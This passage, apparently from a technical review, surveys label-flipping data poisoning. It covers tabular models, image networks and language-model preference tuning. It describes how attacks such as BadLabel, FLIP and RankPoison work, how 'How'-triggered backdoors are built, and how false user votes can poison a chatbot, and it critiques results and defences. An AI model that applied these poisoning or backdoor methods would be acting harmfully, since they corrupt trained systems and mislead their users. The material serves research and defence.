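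All of these optimised attacks assume that the attacker knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm. Xiao and colleagues assumed this to find the worst case, and left the study of attackers with less knowledge to later work. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on inserting hostile examples, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption" and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data from the same source instead. The assumption is much more realistic for an insider with access to the database than for a single annotator, who sees only the examples assigned to them.

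### Tabular data

Wrong labels are hard to notice in tabular data, such as medical or financial records, because judging a row of numbers takes expertise. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, tested attacks on ten tabular data sets with 455 to 1,600 training examples each. Their own attack, Falfa, works on classifiers that output a probability for each class, including the small neural network in their tests. It compares a clean model's probabilities with those of a model trained on flipped labels, and favours flips to classes that have a higher probability in the second model than in the clean one. It then retrains the second model and repeats until the chosen flips stop changing, usually after about two rounds.

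The table shows the accuracy lost when an attacker flipped 10% of the labels. It lists four of the ten data sets and the average over all ten. The ± figures give the spread over five runs.

| Data set | Clean accuracy | Random flips | ALFA | Falfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 100.0% | 1.4 ± 2.3 points | 10.9 ± 2.5 | 10.3 ± 2.9 |
| Phoneme | 85.6% | 3.5 ± 2.9 | 6.8 ± 0.7 | 11.6 ± 2.1 |
| CMC (contraceptive use) | 77.5% | −0.2 ± 0.7 | 3.5 ± 3.0 | 5.7 ± 3.3 |
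| Yeast | 65.8% | −0.2 ± 1.6 | 10.4 ± 4.9 | 2.3 ± 4.6 |
| Average of all ten | 87.3% | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Deliberately chosen label flips did over seven times as much damage as random ones on average. Falfa and ALFA were about equally harmful, but the paper pairs ALFA with a support vector machine and Falfa with a neural network, so the results don't cleanly compare the two methods. Falfa was clearly faster, averaging 22 seconds on the slowest data set, compared with 406 for ALFA. The 2012 attack that inserts hostile examples instead of flipping labels caused an average loss of only 3.4 points.

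Chang and colleagues also looked at how well each model fitted its own training labels. Random flips lowered training and test accuracy at a similar rate, so a developer would have some warning. Under the optimised attacks on Yeast, the hardest data set, training accuracy rose with the number of flips, because the chosen flips had replaced a difficult problem with an easier one.

Nearly all these experiments measure accuracy on test examples with correct labels, which a developer under attack may not have. Suppose an attacker relabels a recognisable group of examples that makes up a tenth of both the training and test sets, and the model learns the resulting labels perfectly. Its real accuracy is 90%, but the developer will measure 100%. Random flips in the test set make measured accuracy too low. With two classes and 20% of the test labels flipped at random, a model that is right 95% of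 the time would score only about 77%. The losses in the table are therefore losses measured with correct labels, and a developer under attack might measure something quite different.

### Flips compared with stronger attacks

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi ask how close an attacker who can only flip labels can come to the damage done by one who can also alter the inputs or send arbitrary corrections to the model during training. They study logistic regression, in which each training example corrects the model's weights in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*x*, where *x* is the example's list of features, *y* is its label (0 or 1) and *p* is the model's current estimate of the chance that the label is 1. Flipping the label changes this correction by exactly plus or minus *x*. An attacker limited to flips can therefore only add or subtract the feature lists of existing examples, while one who sends arbitrary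 corrections can push the model in any direction. Access to more of the training data helps the label-flipping attacker by providing more examples to combine.

Even with this restriction, flipping 0.1% of the labels cut accuracy by about 6% in tests with two classes (handwritten zeros against ones, and photographs of aeroplanes against cars). At 25%, the model did no better than guessing. With all ten classes in each collection, flipping 5% lowered accuracy by 10% to 19%. Accuracy also varied more between runs when there were more classes, with a standard deviation of up to about 2 points for two classes and 10 points for ten.

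The 0.1% figure is strikingly small next to the 2023 results, in which flipping a chosen 10% of the labels caused a loss of about 7.5 points. This attacker chooses new flips on every pass through the data, after inspecting the current model, which probably explains much of the difference. Over 200 passes, a budget of 0.1% could affect up to 20% of the examples, each for one pass. Someone who edits a stored data set once, before training starts, can't adjust the flips as the model changes. The experiment also used unscaled pixel values, which gives each flip a larger effect on the weights and may have made training less stable.

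The experiments included no stronger attack for comparison, so they show that label flips can reduce a simple model to guessing, but not how much larger a budget this requires than an attack that also controls the inputs or the corrections.

### Why a random forest held up better

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested three standard classifiers under the same conditions. It used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes). The attacker picked images at random and gave each a random wrong label.

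| Images and classifier | Clean accuracy | Points lost at 5% flipped | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
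| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each figure comes from a single run with a fixed random seed, so the spread between runs is unknown. Some of the variation is clearly chance, since the forest lost less accuracy on clothing at 20% than at 5%, and the support vector machine lost less at 20% than at 10%. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of test images alone. The forest's losses are all smaller than that and may not be real, while most of the losses for the two linear classifiers are several times larger.

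The paper does not test why the forest did better, but the way forests work may explain it. Each of the forest's 100 decision trees votes and normally trains on a different random sample of the data. A tree may memorise a wrong label, but this affects only images that end up in the same small branch, and the other trees, which divide the images differently, usually outvote it. Random flipping also spreads the wrong labels on images of a "3" across nine other digits, so they don't all favour the same wrong answer. A linear classifier instead uses one set of weights per class for every image, so a single wrong label can slightly affect its output for all images.

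If this explanation is right, the trees' vote should stop helping when the wrong labels agree, because most of the trees will then learn the same mistake. The comparison doesn't include flips chosen by an attacker, but it does include a backdoor attack, which changes images as well as labels. The attacker put a small white square in the corner of 5% of the training images and labelled them all "0". The forest then classified digits 1 to 9 as zeros when they had the square, while its accuracy on digits without the square was 94.80%, slightly higher than before the attack.

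## Experiments on neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between these calculations, in many small steps. Large networks have enough weights to fit almost every training example individually. It is unclear from theory whether this flexibility protects them from wrong labels or makes them more vulnerable, and the results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict.

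### Memorising wrong labels and learning despite them

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as trucks, deer and cats. The new labels had no relation to the photographs, yet a network with 1.6 million weights learned to reproduce all of them. It classified only 9.8% of the test photographs correctly, no better than guessing. When trained on the correct labels with the same settings, the network also reproduced every training label, but it classified 85.8% of the test photographs correctly. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of random labels.

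Neural networks can fit meaningless labels almost perfectly, and the errors appear only on new data. A close fit to the training labels is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this surprised theorists. If networks could represent only simple rules, they would fit meaningless labels poorly.

The other experiment looks far more reassuring. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised 91% of the MNIST test digits. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 were correct and about 10 named each of the wrong digits. About 89% of the labels were therefore wrong, just below the theoretical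 limit of 90% for ten classes. On CIFAR-10, a much deeper network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

The two results are compatible because the first concerns how well a network fits its training set, and the second how well it does on new images. Zhang and colleagues also tested mixtures of correct and random labels. Their networks fitted every mixture perfectly, but errors on new images rose gradually with the share of random labels, and reached the level of guessing only when all the labels were random. A network can memorise many wrong labels and still apply the general pattern to images it has not seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise warns against reading the random-label result as proof that networks can't generalise.

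Memorising does some harm, though. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Its test accuracy peaked at 79.9% but averaged 64.8% over the last ten passes through the data. Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions, so stopping training early can help, but finding the right moment to stop requires test examples with trustworthy labels.

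The experiment with 100 random labels per correct one also makes networks look more resistant to label flipping than they are, because it adds wrong labels without removing correct ones. A flip does both. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. Their network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images to recognise 90% of digits when each image came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

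Rolnick and colleagues suggest that random wrong labels do little harm because their effects mostly cancel out. Each training step averages the corrections from a batch of examples, and random wrong labels shift the weights in different directions, while correct labels reinforce each other. Larger batches made the networks more tolerant of wrong labels, which fits this explanation. The networks also tolerated errors that favoured one particular wrong label, until that label was almost as common as the correct one. But Rolnick and colleagues stress that they studied only errors without an adversary, and an attacker can choose wrong labels that reinforce each other.

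### Flips that defeat noise-tolerant training

Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, and several training methods make use of this. After a few passes through the data, an example with a wrong label usually still has a high loss, the penalty for a prediction that differs from the label. One method, DivideMix, splits the training examples into low-loss and high-loss groups. It uses the labels in the low-loss group and discards the others, but continues to train on the unlabelled images. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, DivideMix reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training.

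BadLabel is an attack on this kind of sorting. It trains a network on the correct labels and keeps a running score of how badly each label would fit each image. It then selects the images with the worst-fitting alternatives and changes each one's label to its worst-fitting class. The flipped images tend to be typical ones far from the decision boundary, and they form clusters. Attacks on support vector machines also did well by flipping easy examples.

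Even such glaring errors are hard to spot by their loss, because a network trained on the flipped data fits the wrong labels before the correct ones. This is perhaps because a cluster of similar images with the same wrong label is a simple pattern. When 40% of the labels were flipped, the wrong ones had lower losses than the correct ones after five passes through the data, and the losses of the two groups later became almost indistinguishable. A method that treats low-loss labels as correct will then keep many wrong labels and discard correct ones.

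The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, taken at the best point in each training run. ProMix is another method for picking out the correctly labelled examples.

| Training method | 20% random | 20% BadLabel | 40% random | 40% BadLabel | 60% random | 60% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 58.8% | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| DivideMix | 96.2% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 58.4% | 94.8% | 28.4% |
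| ProMix | 97.4% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 48.4% | 90.8% | 24.9% |
| Robust DivideMix | 95.5% | 92.1% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 76.5% |

Under BadLabel, ordinary training reaches about 80%, 60% and 40% accuracy when the attacker flips 20%, 40% and 60% of the labels, respectively. We would expect these accuracies if the network learned the wrong labels in the flipped clusters and applied them to similar new images. In theory, an attacker could do more damage with the same number of flips by flipping just over half of each cluster instead of all of it.

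ProMix mostly withstood the attack when 20% of the labels were wrong, losing only 2.4 points. But at 40%, DivideMix was no better than ordinary training, and ProMix was about ten points worse.

Zhang, Song and colleagues also propose a remedy, Robust DivideMix. After a short period of training, it nudges every label in the direction that raises its loss. The losses on flipped labels rise more than those on correct ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The remedy works well in the table but much less well on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When BadLabel flipped 40% of the labels there, Robust DivideMix reached 46.6% accuracy and DivideMix 42.7%, while both reached about 75% with random flips. Robust DivideMix was also designed to counter BadLabel, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who anticipates the nudge.

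BadLabel needs to change at least a fifth of all labels, which few real attackers could do, so it is mainly useful as a stress test. A method that withstands random flips of 60% of the labels, as DivideMix does, may offer no protection against deliberately chosen flips of 40%.

### Forty-eight flips in a traffic-sound classifier

An attacker who targets only one class can succeed with far fewer flips. *Poisoned Acoustics*, published in February 2026, used about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, sorted into six classes. Software turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time, and a small network learned to classify the pictures. The simulated attacker picked truck recordings at random and relabelled them as cars. The experiment used three training runs for each number of flips.

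| Truck labels flipped | Overall accuracy | Trucks classified as cars (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100%) |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100%) |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4%) |

The data set has only about 260 trucks, too few to move overall accuracy much. The paper puts about 182 in the training set, so the 48 flips changed roughly 26% of the truck labels. The earlier figure of one in six came from the paper's rounder estimate that trucks make up 3% of the data. The test set must also have had very few trucks. One result, 94.87%, is exactly what 37 out of 39 trucks would give, and with 39 trucks, a single one could move the attack success rate by 2.6 points.

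The network classified almost every truck as a car, although in theory random flips at this rate should change the answers only for doubtful vehicles. This may be partly because the network was weak to begin with. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answered "car" would be nearly as accurate as this network while getting every truck wrong. A network that had barely learned to recognise trucks might lose that ability after a small disturbance.

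The lack of any trend in the table supports the same conclusion, since four times as many flips did no more harm to trucks. The counts also contain an error, because the largest budget of 192 flips exceeds the 182 trucks in the training set. The study illustrates how a few dozen labels can matter when a class has only a few hundred examples, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many flips an attacker would need against a larger data set or a better network.

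The paper also describes an attempt to plant a backdoor by stamping a small white square on the 48 relabelled spectrograms. The trained network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the square, so the errors came from the flipped labels and not from the trigger.

### A backdoor made from labels alone

FLIP, an attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), makes a network respond to a trigger that appears in none of the training images. It was designed for attackers who can change labels but have no access to the images, such as a group of colluding annotators. In the main experiment, the goal was to make the network classify trucks as deer whenever the picture contained the trigger, without changing how it classified other pictures.

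In outline, the attack has three stages.

1. The attacker privately trains a network with an ordinary backdoor. Its training data includes pictures of trucks with the trigger added and the label "deer". The attacker records how the network's weights change during training.
2. Using only the original, unaltered pictures, the attacker searches for labels that would move the weights in the same way. At this stage a label can be a blend, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
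3. Training data usually allows only one class per picture, so the attacker ranks the pictures by how strongly the blended label favours a wrong class. The attacker flips the highest-ranked ones, up to the flip budget, and leaves the rest correct.

The victim then trains a new network on the unaltered pictures and their labels, some of which the attacker has flipped. The new network's weights change in roughly the same way as those of the attacker's private network did, so it learns much the same backdoor.

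Jha and colleagues tried three triggers on CIFAR-10: a faint wave of light and dark stripes across the whole picture, a small black-and-white patch in each corner, and a change to three pixels. The table gives averages over ten runs. Its clean accuracy figures are for the stripe trigger, and accuracy was similar for the other two.

| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success, stripes | Attack success, corner patches | Attack success, three pixels |
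|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With 3% of labels flipped, the classifier labeled almost every truck with stripes as a deer, and its clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* repeated this test three years later. The attack success rate was 99.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points, from 92.6% to 89.5%. The main result therefore held up in an independent test. With the patch trigger, the same paper reported a success rate of only 32.4%, but it put the patch in one corner instead of four, so the test wasn't an exact repetition.

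In the repeat study, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on pictures of trucks, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so the attack relabelled about a quarter of the class, about the same share as in the traffic-sound study. But here most ordinary trucks must still have been classified correctly. Trucks are a tenth of the test pictures, so even if they accounted for the whole three-point loss of accuracy, it would amount to about 30% of them.

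The choice of pictures matters a great deal. When Jha and colleagues relabelled random trucks as deer instead, they needed around ten times as many flips to plant the backdoor, and accuracy on clean pictures fell sharply.

Attackers don't need to know everything about the victim's system. Labels designed for one type of network achieved 98% success against a larger one. Knowing only part of the training data weakened the attack more than guessing the wrong type of network did. Success fell to 40% when the victim started with a large pretrained network and trained only its last layer, an increasingly common way to build a classifier. The size and variety of the dataset also affect success. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes than CIFAR-10, 1,500 flips achieved 57% success.

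The attacker still has to obtain many of the training pictures, change whichever labels the method selects, and later add the trigger to the inputs they want misclassified. An annotator who sees a random 3% of the pictures couldn't flip the 1,500 best labels to flip out of 50,000, but someone could do it if they were able to edit the stored labels.

A variant, softFLIP, applies when a model supplies the labels, as in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network learns from the class probabilities that a "teacher" network assigns to each picture. SoftFLIP chooses these probabilities to plant a backdoor, and it reliably passes the backdoor on to the student. It is stronger than FLIP because it can use blended labels without rounding them. Many researchers had considered distillation safe as long as the pictures were clean, and it was safe with an ordinary backdoored teacher, where the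 trigger worked on the teacher 99.9% of the time but on the student only 0.2% of the time.

### Why a network can learn a trigger it has never seen

It may seem impossible for a network to learn about stripes from pictures without the stripes. A simpler classifier shows how it can happen. In logistic regression, as described earlier, each training example corrects the weights in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*x*. Here *x* lists the picture's pixel values, and *y* is 1 for "deer" and 0 for "truck". Adding a trigger pattern *t* to a picture changes its score by *w* · *t*, the sum of each weight times the matching pixel of the trigger. If the weights start at zero, then apart from a constant factor

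*w* · *t* = Σ (*y* − *p*)(*x* · *t*), summed over all the corrections made in training

The term *x* · *t* measures how much an ordinary picture resembles the trigger, and it is rarely exactly zero. A truck with vertical panels, for example, might resemble stripes very slightly. Relabelling that truck as a deer raises its contribution to the sum by *x* · *t*. One such flip has almost no effect, but hundreds can add up to a strong response to the stripes, even though no single picture contains the pattern.

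In a neural network, the similarity of raw pixels is a poor guide to which labels to flip, because the network transforms the picture through many layers before classifying it. Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of the pictures whose pixels most resembled the trigger, and this worked little better than flipping the labels of random trucks. FLIP works because it chooses labels for whole batches of pictures together, based on their effect on the weights. Early in the search, the corrections to the weights from the relabelled pictures pointed in nearly the same direction as those from correctly labelled ones. After about 200 batches, they abruptly began to resemble the corrections from pictures that contained the trigger.

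This explains the mechanism but not why FLIP picks the pictures it does. Labels designed for one network often work on another, so Jha and colleagues suspect some intrinsic relationship between certain pictures and the trigger, but they don't identify it. Someone checking the data cannot find this backdoor by searching the training images for a suspicious pattern, so any evidence has to come from the labels or the trained network.

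### Labels that take effect without training

All of these attacks work by changing a network's weights during training. The tabular models mentioned earlier instead read their labelled rows, called the context, each time they make a prediction. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, from November 2026, tested two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on telling malicious network traffic from harmless traffic. The context had 2,000 rows, half malicious and half harmless. The attacker relabelled some malicious rows as harmless. The models then classified 1,000 new, correctly labelled rows, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

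Flipping a small share of the labels had little effect. On the CIC-IDS2017 network-traffic dataset, accuracy with 10% of labels flipped was still 99.6% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.2% for TabICL. The two models differed when 20% of labels were flipped.

| Traffic collection | TabPFN-2.5, 20% flipped | TabICL, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 98.9% ± 0.3 | 88.2% ± 7.3 |
| N-BaIoT | 99.6% ± 0.1 | 86.9% ± 6.1 |

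If the percentage refers to the whole context, as it does in the paper's backdoor test, a 20% budget means relabelling 400 of the 1,000 malicious rows. An ideal classifier would then call a row malicious only if its true chance of being malicious was above about 83%. Nearly every row in both collections is either clearly malicious or clearly not, so the flipped labels should in theory do little damage. TabPFN-2.5 performs much as predicted, but TabICL does considerably worse, and its losses vary widely between samples of rows.

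For comparison, the researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard classifier, on correct labels, and its accuracy stayed at 99.8%. This confirmed that the damage came from the context, but it can't show whether trained models withstand flipped labels better than models that read labels from the context when making predictions.

These results don't show the most damage that label flips can do to such models, because the attacker didn't select rows for their effect. A backdoor attack on the same models changed both numbers and labels in just 10 of the 2,000 rows. It made TabPFN-2.5 classify 95.9% of malicious rows with the trigger as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. The experiments did not test whether carefully chosen label flips could have a similar effect. Recovery is simpler for these models because they are not trained on the rows, so their weights never change. Once someone finds and corrects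 the wrong labels, those labels no longer affect the next prediction, whereas a conventional network would have to be retrained.

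## Experiments on preference labels for language models

Developers tune many language models on preference labels. To create a label, someone reads a question and two possible answers and records which answer is better. Flipping the label swaps the winner and the loser but leaves the question and both answers unchanged.

A wrong preference label is harder to recognise than a truck labelled "deer". Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences are subjective, so a judgement that looks suspicious may only reflect unusual taste.

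### How swapping the winner reverses the training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the labels to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then tune the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with an algorithm called PPO. The reward model is in effect a classifier of pairs, whose two classes are "A is better" and "B is better". It normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which R(A) and R(B) are the two scores:

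chance that A beats B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", A is "Canberra" and B is "Sydney". A half-trained reward model scores them 1 and 0, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the label favours A, training widens the gap between the scores by an amount proportional to the remaining 27%. If someone has swapped the winner, training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 73%. The wrong label has a larger effect because the model already gave the correct answer a higher probability. If the data contains many judgements of the same pair, a flexible model will learn to prefer the answer that most of them favour, as with the fake invoices.

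Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and applies the same formula to the language model. An answer's score then depends on how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the original model was.

A flip changes the correction by a fixed amount, whatever the current scores, as in logistic regression. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses the equivalent result for DPO in simplified models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. In these models, an attacker can calculate each flip's effect on the training signal in advance. In a real language model, the features change during training, so the calculation is only approximate.

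### Promoting a single answer

Wu and colleagues built a reward model from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public set of about 30,000 answer pairs, each labeled to show which answer is less harmful. The attacker wanted the reward model to rank one target answer above the others, and the researchers picked the answer that a cleanly trained model scored lowest. The attacker flipped the labels of pairs in which the losing answer resembled the target. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave the attack a 100% success rate and hardly changed accuracy on test pairs.

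This figure comes from a single run on data that was unusually favourable to the attack. Wu and colleagues explain that the data set contains many identical answers, so a few flips can reverse most of the judgements about one answer. In their tests on simulated robots, where the labels compared sequences of movements, flipping 10% of the labels gave success rates from just over 50% to about 90%.

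The attack also affected the language model. After RLHF with 1% of the labels flipped, the model chose a randomly selected target answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack. With 5% flipped, it chose the target answer 99% of the time.

### Making every answer longer

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to change a model's general behavior instead of promoting one answer. Their attack, RankPoison, makes a model write longer answers, which cost more because many companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word). The researchers also used LLaMA-7B, with a larger version of the same data set, and flipped 5% of its labels. RankPoison flips the labels of pairs in which a much longer answer lost, but avoids pairs where the flip would most disturb the safety training. For comparison, the researchers flipped the same number of labels on pairs chosen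 at random from those in which the longer answer lost.

| Labels | Answers longer than the clean model's | Average length | Harmful answers | Reward model's accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 63 tokens | 7.4% | 69.9% |
| 5% flipped at random | 57.1% | 74 tokens | 13.7% | 69.9% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 73.1% | 86 tokens | 9.9% | 69.0% |

If the flips had no effect, about half of the answers would be longer than the clean model's, so 57% is a small change and 73% a substantial one. The reward model preferred the longer answer in 42% of test pairs before the attack and 50% after it, so the flips removed its preference for short answers without making it favour long ones.

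The last two columns show that random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers but barely changed the reward model's measured accuracy, so a held-out test can miss the damage. Wang and colleagues also found that a more accurate reward model does not reliably make the tuned language model safer.

In another version, the attacker flipped labels only for questions beginning with "How". The tuned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of these questions and 54% of others. Changing labels alone had created a backdoor with an ordinary word as its trigger. The reward model's safety accuracy fell from 71% to 60% on "How" questions and stayed at about 70% on the rest. A developer who tested the "How" questions separately, with trustworthy labels, would have seen the drop.

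### DPO and PPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, report that an attacker can make a DPO-tuned model harmful by poisoning 0.5% of the data, while earlier work on PPO needed about 4%. In the 0.5% attack, the attacker changed labels and also added a trigger to the end of each poisoned question. An annotator who only picks the better answer could not add that trigger.

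The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's public harmlessness data set. The attacker first tuned a model on the correct labels, then poisoned the pairs where this model's preferences most strongly matched those labels. When 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) were poisoned, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to questions containing the trigger at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Reaching the same rating with randomly chosen pairs took 4% of the data set.

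DPO and PPO were about equally vulnerable when the attacker chose pairs at random. DPO looked weaker only when the attacker could choose the pairs well, and choosing them by their difference in reward had not helped in the earlier PPO study. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model gives some protection, but comparing two studies is not enough to establish that. The best pairs to poison also differ between models. Llama 2's list had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, so an attacker without access to the victim's model might lose much of the advantage of choosing pairs.

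Flipping labels without a trigger was far less effective. Even when choosing which pairs to flip, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels, which did as much harm as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random leaves them with no information about which answer is safer, so the attack effectively cancelled the safety training.

The flip budgets in these studies (0.3%, 5% and 25%) differ so widely largely because the attackers had different goals. Reversing the ranking of one often-repeated answer takes few flips. Changing a general tendency, such as how long the answers are, takes more, and making a model harmful on every subject means overcoming most of the correct labels. The percentages are also not minimums, since *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) found that existing attacks can often reach the same result with fewer flips.

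### False votes on new answers

All of these attackers flip judgements in an existing data set, so they must be able to edit it or work as annotators. Chatbot users can't change anyone else's judgement, but they can ask questions of their own choosing and vote the answers up or down, much as email users can misreport spam. A false vote adds a new example with a wrong label, so it is a label flip only in NIST's broader sense.

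Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attack by a user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's responses. They tuned Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. They used KTO, a method that learns from individual up and down votes instead of comparisons between pairs of responses. They then tested the model with open questions and with questions that offered a true and a false answer.

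| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's access | False or insecure option chosen | Appeared in answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| An invented animal | Prompts and votes | 51–65% (5% before) | Only with far more votes |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 81% (34% before) | Only with far more votes |
| Insecure program code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

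The first two rows show how much access matters, since both attackers supplied a tenth of the data. The attacker with direct access made the model state the falsehood almost every time, while the attacker who could only vote made it choose the falsehood from a list but not produce it unprompted. In a larger test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of open answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it.

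The attack was also much weaker with DPO, at 11% on the two-option questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues' numbers do not support their claim that this is comparable to KTO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between learning a preference and acting on it. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, DPO taught models to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

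Adding more honest votes did little to reduce the effect of the false ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all shift the model in the same direction, while votes on unrelated subjects barely counteract them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reported a similar result for initial training, where about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of up to 13 billion parameters. Limiting how much each user contributes would make the voting attack harder, unless the attacker had many accounts.

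### How closely the tests resemble systems in use

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 or early 2024 and far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Size alone may not make a model more resistant, though. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studied poisoned preference data in 22 models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant.

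The training pipelines were also probably simpler than commercial ones. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model only on harmlessness labels and gave the attacker the whole data set. Hillel and colleagues note that companies may have safeguards outsiders cannot test. The experiments show that standard tuning methods respond to false preferences, but they can't show how many flips or votes would change a particular commercial chatbot.

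### Defences for preference data

Checks for unusual examples mostly failed. Wu and colleagues tried three defences on the language-model data with 0.3% of labels flipped, and none made a significant difference. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, which lowered RankPoison's success from 73% to 65% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. Pathmanathan and colleagues also had little success removing high-loss pairs. When they removed the 10% with the lowest loss, they caught about 60% of the well-chosen poisoned pairs but missed most of the randomly selected ones. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which added false pairs instead of flipping existing ones, also found detection ineffective, but training the reward model and the language model on separate data did weaken the attack.

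Newer defences try to limit the damage without identifying the flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes deleting the pairs whose flips could do the most harm, whether or not those labels have been flipped. In a test on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, deletion reduced the distance between the resulting model and one trained on correct labels from 0.155 to 0.018. However, the attacker in that test had flipped the highest-impact pairs, which are the ones the defence deletes. Against an attacker who steered the model towards a chosen target, the distance with deletion was only 9% lower than with a penalty on large changes to the model. With fewer flips, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit. The tests used simplified models with fixed features, not full language models.

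*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead corrects labels that conflict with the model's predictions. In simulations, this method did best when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped, and it reduced performance only slightly when all were correct. However, rDPO, another method designed for noisy preferences, was more vulnerable than others to the deliberate attacks in *PoisonBench*.

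### When a language model supplies the labels

Developers can also ask a language model, called a judge, which of two answers is better. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used a judge's choices as the training labels for direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers had the judge compare each pair twice and kept the roughly 80% on which its choices agreed. A small model trained on 89 of these pairs won 18 of 24 blind comparisons and lost 2. The repeated comparison removes inconsistent labels, but it would miss a judge's consistent bias.

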